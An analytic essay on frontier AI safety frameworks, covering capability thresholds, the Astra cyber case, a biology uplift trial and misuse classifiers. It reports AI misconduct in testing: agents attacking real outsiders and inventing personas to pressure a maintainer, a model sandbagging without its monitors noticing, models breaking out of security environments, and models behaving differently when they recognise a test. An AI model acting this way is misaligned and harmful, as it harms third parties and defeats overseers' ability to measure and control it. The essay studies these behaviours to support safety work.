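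The same critique observes that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities. The framework said OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still promised a revision, even though the company had already announced that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused or delayed part of the work on Astra, continued the rest under stricter controls, and decided on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. The definition of Critical drew the company's attention as intended, but OpenAI was still working out its response when it needed one.

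Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, has no threshold for cyberattack, so an Anthropic model as good at breaking into computers as Astra would not cross any threshold because of that skill. This is the clearest disagreement between the two companies about which capabilities belong on the list. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks that the company prioritises, and Anthropic (2026) confirms that it remains free to pause development in any circumstances.

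### Replication and sabotage

Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself to other computers, acquires money or computing power to keep the copies running, and resists attempts to shut it down. Company policies now give it less weight than they once did. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, made it a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint that prompted further tests, because it had concluded that the ability levels it first considered did not require those safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold for it. OpenAI keeps replication among its Research Categories and may track it later.

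The criteria help explain this. Replication clearly meets the last criterion, because widely scattered copies are as hard to recall as published weights. It does much less well on severity, since an idle copy on a rented server harms nobody. The harm comes from what the copies do next, which will often be a cyberattack or something else that developers already track. OpenAI defines the category to exclude cases that rely on a tracked capability, which leaves rather few cases. Replication is better treated as something that makes other dangerous capabilities worse. It needs a regulator when it appears together with one of them, because it removes the option of switching the system off.

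Sabotage is a harder case. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. If a company relies on one to write code, train later models and analyse safety tests, the model could quietly corrupt all three. Anthropic's threshold for this risk depends partly on how a model is used. A model reaches it when people rely on the model heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and deceit, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. The same model could therefore reach the threshold inside an AI company but not in a travel agency. This means a regulator can regulate a model's access as well as the model itself.

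OpenAI's criteria give a doubtful result for sabotage. It is not instantaneous, its harm is indirect, and it is hard to measure because a capable saboteur would behave well when tested. OpenAI therefore lists undermining safeguards as a Research Category, but if it finds this tendency in a model with High or Critical capabilities, it requires its safeguards to withstand it. Anthropic thinks developers should make a strong argument that sabotage will not happen, using evidence about the model's capabilities, its tendencies and how closely people watch it.

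Anthropic's treatment seems better. The existing controls, such as code review and limited permissions, are the ones companies use against dishonest employees. They rely on a saboteur working at human speed and not doing much of the reviewing.

### Automated AI research

A model that automates AI research does not directly injure anyone, so it might not meet a literal reading of the severity criterion. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for this capability anyway. Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly, and OpenAI fears that new capabilities would appear faster than its oversight could identify them. People disagree about where the threshold should be, and Anthropic has reworded its definition twice in 2026.

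Automated research speeds up AI development, but the people overseeing it work no faster than before. No existing control addresses this. Market competition corrects many other faults but makes this one worse, since each developer gains by being first to automate its research.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI used to check its models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people, but in April 2025 it dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for it to its own safety framework. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* contrasts the two decisions and notes that people could use a manipulative model to create very effective propaganda.

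Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes situations. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company's new tests for this include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

OpenAI said it made this decision because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company forbids the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and supports technical standards and state laws for recording where digital content came from. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also argued that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

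This argument has some force, because the success of a propaganda campaign depends on who receives the messages, how often and from whom, none of which can be observed while a model is in a laboratory. The same paragraph may be an honest advertisement or part of a fraud, depending on where it appears. A developer can detect the campaign itself by watching for hundreds of accounts pushing the same story.

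But monitoring of this kind is error control, and the errors are unusually hard to see. A voter who has been manipulated usually doesn't know it, unlike a company, which knows at once when an attacker has locked its files. The developer can also monitor only its own service, so for an open-weight model it would have no test result from before release and no monitoring afterward. The harm from persuasion does not show up as deaths or dollars, but that is not a good reason to leave persuasion out, because the scale may be wrong.

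The disagreement is about whether more persuasive AI would change outcomes much. Political parties, advertisers and churches have long tried to persuade people, and people are fairly resistant. If a better model only produces slightly better leaflets, existing election law and online platforms' moderators can probably cope. But these controls were not designed for a model that can hold a patient, personal conversation with each of ten million voters. Tests with human participants could help show which scenario is closer to the truth, so it seems a mistake to give them up, even if most of the eventual regulator turns out to belong outside the model.

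OpenAI has in a sense brought the category back. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework has capability tiers for the others but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

Translation is a useful contrast because it is also a language skill with a vast number of users. It is easy to measure, and it could conceivably lead to serious harm, because a mistranslated dose can kill a patient and a good translator can help a fraudster work in a new language. But human translators make similar mistakes, one error seldom hurts many people, and a hospital can have a second translator check a medicine leaflet. Courts and professional standards already deal with negligence. Translation therefore fails the criteria of severity and insufficient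 existing controls. It does best on measurability, which alone does not justify regulation.

### Where the frameworks agree and differ

Many more than three companies now set capability thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share.

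Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes further measures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, reports that version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April 2026, covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, as well as AI research and misalignment. The update also introduced a second type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some of these areas, according to a later addition to the company's announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

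Under the EU code of practice, by contrast, the developer has to describe how it assesses and limits systemic risks, and OpenAI defined its own tiers. For cyberattack and for chemical and biological weapons, the upper two tiers in OpenAI's document are almost word for word the High and Critical thresholds of its voluntary framework. The tiers for loss of control are new. The highest describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade human control without monitors reliably noticing. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except for self-improvement.

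| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI's voluntary framework, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI's document for the EU code and Californian law, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Covered | Three tiers |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Two thresholds | Covered | Three tiers |
| Replication and sabotage | Threshold for sabotage only | Under research | Misalignment covered | Three exploratory tiers for loss of control |
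| Automated AI research | Threshold | Two thresholds | Covered | Included in loss of control |
| Persuasion | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Covered | Listed without tiers |

Agreement is strongest on weapons and AI research. Weapons have obvious victims and have long been an international concern, while AI companies can observe AI research in their own offices. There is less agreement about capabilities whose harm depends on how other people and institutions respond.

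All of these lists assume that danger comes from particular skills. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, questioned that assumption in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) and proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass people in general capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it could do far more than people can understand. On this view, a model might stay below every threshold for a specific skill and still need a regulator. The worry is reasonable, but customers pay for general capability, so limiting it would cost much more than filtering questions about pathogens. The proposal does not say who would enforce the limits.

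### Risks without an owner

A company's framework covers only its own models, which leaves some risks with no one responsible for them. OpenAI concluded that persuasion needed solutions from society, but no institution is responsible for providing them. Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem, because companies have the models but lack the classified knowledge, while governments have the knowledge but may lack access to the models.

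Developers can also easily avoid taking responsibility for risks that depend on several of them. Anthropic openly separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and explains that a developer who paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace. That may well be true, but it means that nobody has committed to following the stricter set of measures unconditionally. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

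OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible for one company, but if every developer applied them, each could measure itself against the least careful of the others, and standards could fall gradually even if each step were defensible on its own.

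Some of the frameworks' omissions are reasonable. A policy that tried to cover every harm would give less attention to the worst ones, and both companies have other rules for lesser harms. Manipulation also reappears in OpenAI's legal document, which suggests that outside obligations can lead a company to assign at least nominal responsibility for a neglected risk. But a company's decision not to track a capability shows only that the capability did not meet that company's criteria, so someone else still has to consider whether it needs a regulator.

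The following table applies all six tests, with measurability affecting only the kind of regulator:

| Capability | Main harm | What a regulator would have to do | Nearest existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Mass death, with no way to recall a contagious agent | Keep expert help from attackers while legitimate scientists go on working | Filters and restricted access on AI services; guarded materials |
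| Cyberattack | Disabled hospitals, utilities and industrial plants | Separate attackers from defenders, and stop a model that attacks on its own | Software updates; restricted access to the strongest models |
| Autonomous replication | Loss of the option to switch a dangerous system off | Keep copies from escaping and cut off their money and computing power | Network isolation; account checks by hosting companies |
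| Sabotage by misaligned systems | Corrupted safety tests and successor models | Limit the model's access and check its work without relying on its honesty | Code review, permissions and monitoring of AI agents |
| Automated AI research | Other dangers arriving faster than people can respond | Slow development until the other regulators catch up | Voluntary pauses and company thresholds |
| Mass persuasion | Manipulated elections and public decisions | Detect coordinated campaigns, including those run on open-weight models | Election law, platform moderation and monitoring by developers |
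| Translation | Individual errors, occasionally fatal | Nothing beyond what existing institutions do | Second translators, professional standards and negligence law |

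## Measuring capability

A capability threshold has no effect until someone determines whether a model has crossed it. Developers do this with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The evaluation is the sensor in the control loop, because developers and agencies choose safeguards based on its result. If the result understates the model's capabilities, the safeguards will be too weak, and if it overstates them, the developer will delay or restrict something harmless.

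### From threat model to decision

To find out whether a new AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, by what route, and which steps they could not manage without help. If its writers overlook a route, nobody tests for it and the AI model looks safer than it is. They can also misjudge which step is hardest. If most would-be attackers fail at keeping cells alive, an AI model that can explain only the theory is less dangerous than its test scores suggest.

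The evaluators then choose tasks. They can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use substitutes, the cheapest of which is a set of written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual biology question sets cover factual knowledge and short computer exercises, whereas laboratory work takes manual skill and can go on for days. Experts also write the questions in technical language that a novice might not know how to use. Both features exaggerate how much a novice would gain from the model. Contamination does too, because a model can score well from memory if the questions and answers were in its training data. A badly specified task makes a model look weaker, because nobody can solve a problem when necessary information is missing.

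The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Evaluators learn little about ability from a refusal, because a determined attacker may find a way round it. They therefore switch off the filters, supply tools, try different prompts and let the model work for a long time. Most mistakes at this stage make the model look weaker than it is. Evaluators may have only a few weeks to test a model that attackers can work on for as long as it is available. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable an agent appears to be. A model might also underperform deliberately, a behaviour called sandbagging that OpenAI still treats as a subject for research. Evaluators can also make a model look too capable by giving it better tools or more expert guidance than the attacker in the threat model would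 have.

Scoring can also introduce errors. A model can pass a test by cheating, for example by finding a stored answer instead of solving the problem. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless somebody reads the test records, a model that cheats will seem better at the tested skill than it is. Finding the shortcut is also a skill, though, and perhaps a worrying one. All-or-nothing scoring can make a model seem less capable than it is, because a model that gets nine out of ten steps right receives the same zero as one that gets none right.

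The developer then compares the score with the threshold. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, so someone has to decide what score amounts to, say, meaningful help for a novice. They may set that score too high or too low. Tests also tend to underestimate what a model will be able to do, because they use the tools available at the time, and people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

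Finally, somebody has to decide what to do, and because the result is seldom clear, the decision depends a lot on how they treat doubt. A company that tests its own model loses money for each week of delay, which gives it a reason to interpret an unclear result as a sign of low capability. These errors don't reliably cancel out. In biology, written questions probably overstate the danger while hurried elicitation understates it, but nobody knows by how much in either case.

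### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic published the third version of its policy in February 2026, it said that its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests its staff could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low. It also lacked a strong argument that the risk was high, because passing these tests does not prove that a novice with the model could make a weapon. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

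The quick tests check for something a model must have to help an attacker, such as textbook knowledge of viruses, but it would need much more. The tests were useful while models failed them, because a model without that knowledge could hardly guide anyone through the laboratory work. A pass removes that reassurance but doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Once every new model passes, evaluators can no longer use the tests to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

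Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had also hoped that when a model clearly crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would help persuade other developers and governments to act as well. The ambiguous result gave it only a weak case for asking them to do so.

Harder question sets would help for a while. A more direct approach is to give novices a model and a laboratory, and see whether they get further than novices without the model.

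### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the organisers blocked AI tools for the other 76.

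The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, was one of the two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

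Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three middle tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results were more favourable to the models. No task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants, but the group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five. For growing cells, the rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, which narrowly misses the usual standard for significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but this comparison is less trustworthy because it leaves out the dropouts. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate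 steps across the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

They decided to pool all five tasks only after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

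The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the three tasks, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore rather weak evidence that the models had no effect.

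The trial's results also depended on how well novices could elicit the models' capabilities. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, although the work included judging the health of cells by eye. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences, and novices were poorly equipped to notice the errors. A better-trained group might have got more help from the same models.

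Other features of the design made the work easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and kept them separate, so someone who completed them all might not have been able to run the whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is fairly reassuring about untrained people using mid-2025 models, but much less so about skilled users or later models.

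OpenAI and Anthropic each released a stronger model before the eight weeks were over. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Six days later, Anthropic complained in general terms that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Some of the delay is unavoidable because better AI does not make cells grow faster.

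Slow trials are still useful for calibrating fast tests. If evaluators know both how a model scored on written questions and how much it helped people in a laboratory, they can better estimate how helpful the next model would be from its written score alone. The relationship between the two may not hold for stronger models, but this is still better than having only the written score.

### Astra and the burden of proof

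Cyber capability is easier to measure because evaluators can test a model on the same software that hospitals and banks use. An attack that works in the test would usually work outside it too.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert opinion. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, described the evaluations as preliminary and published no scores.

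Better evidence followed over the next three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built the set of 20 recent flaws described earlier, on which Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. Those two are the most convincing part of the benchmark evidence, because Astra could not have learned them from its training data. Astra also ran its own code on the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text.

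Based on this evidence and the experts' tests on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical definition. This took some extrapolation, because the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" but OpenAI's published examples involve one browser and one operating system. Still, it would be odd to wait until a model had broken into many critical systems before concluding that it could.

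On the simplest reading of a threshold, a model counts as below it until someone shows otherwise. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording in August reversed this burden of proof, so Astra counted as above the threshold until someone could show that it was below. The choice matters only when the evidence is unclear, which is now usually the case for frontier models.

There is a simple argument for the cautious version. Suppose that extra safeguards cost *C*, and that they would prevent a harm of size *H* if the model really is dangerous. If *p* is the probability that it is, the safeguards are worth having whenever

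*p* > *C*/*H*

If the harm would be a hundred times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a 1% chance that the model is above the threshold is enough to justify them. A developer who is 90% sure that the model is below the threshold should still add them. Real safeguards prevent only part of the harm, which raises the required probability, but it stays low for the worst harms.

The cautious version will become less useful for deciding which models need the strongest safeguards. As models outgrow the tests, developers will be unable to rule out danger for more and more of them, including some that are harmless. Putting the burden of proof on developers also protects people less if developers can meet it by their own standards. OpenAI set the burden of proof, ran most of the tests it has described, and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

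### When the test does the harm

Realism makes cyber tests more informative but also more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

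AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of containment. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. In some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, and the agent's instructions implied that there was no legitimate solution, but agents went out of bounds in correctly configured runs too. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that models trained to behave well would need that instruction.

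The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anyone who runs such tests faces a similar problem, because they have to choose the precautions before they know how capable the model is.

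Other evaluators had similar trouble. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the testing company Irregular mistakenly gave OpenAI's models internet access, and the models hacked a real website with the same name as a made-up company in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other people's systems during tests. One evaluation partner had built all of these tests and told the models they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four cases.

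In Shovelain's terms, a capability evaluation is itself a capacity that needs a safety regulator. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during the test.

AISI also investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in October in a simulation without internet access. Before the model resumed its task, they edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

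Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly about the maintainer. After about four of the edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it kept attacking when it returned to the task. They think its reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it finish the job, since its invalid arguments always supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect. Evaluators can easily ask a model what it should do, but the answers may not predict what it will do.

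### When the model recognises the test

A simulation without internet access is safer, but a model may recognise it as artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measures how reliably each frontier model detects a test and how recognisable each test is, so evaluators can replace the most obvious ones.

The main danger in a capability test is that the model recognises the test and underperforms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being detected by the company's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result is not evidence that Astra tends to do this.

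When a model recognises that its behaviour is being tested, this can distort the result in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, while three newer Claude models did so in 1% or less. The newer models were also far more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

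With Astra, the distortion may have gone the other way. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had reasoned as though the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such behaviour seriously, because in real use some models also describe their surroundings as simulated.

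OpenAI had tested for a similar tendency and got the opposite ranking. When OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead, GPT-5.6 Sol took the chance in 56% of tests and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Sol attacked in 7% of runs, far less often than Astra. The two tests differed in many ways, and either could be the better guide to real use. Anyone who had read only one would have been too confident about which model was safer. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

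### Lower and upper bounds

If a model succeeds at a task, and nobody finds that it cheated or remembered the answer, its success sets a lower bound on its capability. Failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and computing power used in the test, and someone with more patience may do better. To treat a failure as an upper bound, evaluators have to show that they tried as hard as any attacker would and that the model was not holding back.

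Tests can sometimes set an upper bound on a model's capability. The quick biology tests did so for as long as models failed them, because the questions were easier than anything an attacker would need to do. Hong and colleagues found a statistical bound: their pooled estimate probably rules out more than a 2.6-fold improvement at a typical task, but only for novices using models from mid-2025.

Developers who have only a lower bound on a model's capability can leave a margin by adding safeguards well before the measured capability reaches the threshold. The margin has to allow for progress during the evaluation as well as for weak elicitation. AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Suppose that it doubles every four months, that an evaluation takes eight months, and that models become dangerous when they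 can complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours. Task length would then quadruple during the evaluation, so the developer would need safeguards in place by the time its models could complete 10-hour tasks, or earlier if the evaluators had failed to elicit the models' full capability.

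## Blocking misuse in the model's service and in the outside world

A developer may still be able to release a model that could help someone make a weapon, provided that reliable safeguards prevent people from misusing that capability. Some safeguards are part of the developer's own service. Others operate outside AI companies, for instance at a firm that makes DNA to order, and work whichever model the attacker used.

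### One request through a hosted model

Suppose someone opens an account with an AI company and asks its model how to grow a dangerous virus. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the company's computers and people use it over the internet, so the company can intervene at several points.

As a first barrier to misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests. The model can use the whole conversation to judge a request, but it usually cannot tell who is asking.

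The next barrier is a filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. It checks the request, then checks the answer as the model writes it, and can cut the answer off partway. A filter can also send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. The launch text, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, explains that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A student whose homework question sets off the filter still gets a decent answer. The filter can be set to refuse instead, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release.

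Fable 5 tells users when the weaker model has taken over. Users who know about a mistaken switch can complain, which helps the developer find its filter's errors. Anthropic had also limited the model's usefulness for AI research without telling users, but Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company had reversed that policy by the day after the release.

The company may also know who pays for the account, what the user asked last month, and whether hundreds of other accounts behave the same way. It can slow the account down, ask for identification or close it.

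Some users have a good reason to ask about dangerous viruses. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might type the same sentence, and a filter cannot tell them apart from that sentence alone. Anthropic's safety policy therefore provides for exemptions, in which the company relaxes the filters for a user after checking who they are.

The last safeguard is human investigation, which can catch misuse that filters miss. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report on misuse it had found and disrupted over roughly the previous eight months. As summarised in The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026), one operation ran more than 4,700 invented personas on over 20 dating apps, and another, linked to China, hit about 50 organisations. There is no reason for a filter to block a single affectionate message, but thousands of them from related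 accounts are plainly a fraud. Investigators mostly find such operations after they have begun, which is tolerable for dating fraud, where stopping the operation protects the next victim, but much less so for misuse that could cause a pandemic. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, so the report does not show how many it missed.

### How the filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's basic method for training a classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is allowed and which is not. A language model then generates many example conversations of both kinds, and the developers train the classifier on them. When the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain it.

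The classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer sets the score at which the filter blocks it. A lower cut-off stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the 2025 filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, which is a large expense for a company that pays for the computing behind every answer.

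Ready-made filters are no substitute. A polite question about a pathogen contains no toxic language, so a standard classifier for such language can miss it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested one on biology requests to two models. At one setting, the classifier blocked 4.4% of legitimate requests to one model and 7.7% to the other, and it was no better at picking out the riskier requests.

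*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed Anthropic's design so that the filter judges each answer together with the question, because an instruction to keep something warm overnight could come from a yoghurt recipe or a virus laboratory. This made the filter stronger but increased its compute use by 50%. The paper then added a first stage that uses little compute, checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a second stage that uses more. The first stage can flag conversations readily because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

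The last change was to replace the cheap first stage with something cheaper still. While a model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*s are activations, the *w*s are weights and *b* is a constant. The higher *z* is, the more likely the text is to be harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

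Training the probe was awkward because it has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole conversation. If two conversations open with the same chemistry homework and only one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the passages that the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not block a harmless answer.

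In the finished system, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final score for those conversations is 55% the probe's score and 45% the classifier's. This combined score works better than either score alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because they agreed more often, including when they were wrong.

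The table compares the finished system with its predecessors, starting with a later version of the 2025 design. All of these systems cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Filter | Computing cost, with the first design as 100 | Share of real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Answer judged together with question | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
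| Two stages | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The saving in computing is the firmest result. The first design added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model in 2025. On that basis, the newest adds something like 0.8%, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. It is less certain that the newest system is stronger than the previous one. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system, and at the previous system's rate they would have found fewer than two.

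Filters can still be defeated. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 after the US government claimed that the model's safeguards could be bypassed.

### The cost to legitimate users

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. That rate is negligible for most users, but dangerous requests are presumably far rarer. Suppose one query in a million comes from somebody who really wants a weapon. Out of a million queries, the filter stops 500, of which at most one is from the attacker. Even a filter that never missed an attacker would be wrong about more than 99% of the people it stopped, and those people are not a random sample of the public. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe,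 used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

A filter's effect on users depends heavily on how broadly the developer sets it, as Fable 5 shows. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology blocked, because it could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and the company did not yet have a more precise filter. A biologist would have noticed the difference. At launch, fewer than 5% of all sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. That figure is not comparable with one query in 2,000, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects.

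In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that the company had rewritten the rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, these changes cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. People can now ask the full model about their lab results or a biology course. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

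Some of that restriction is hard to avoid. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure drop sharply. To address this, Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive filters.

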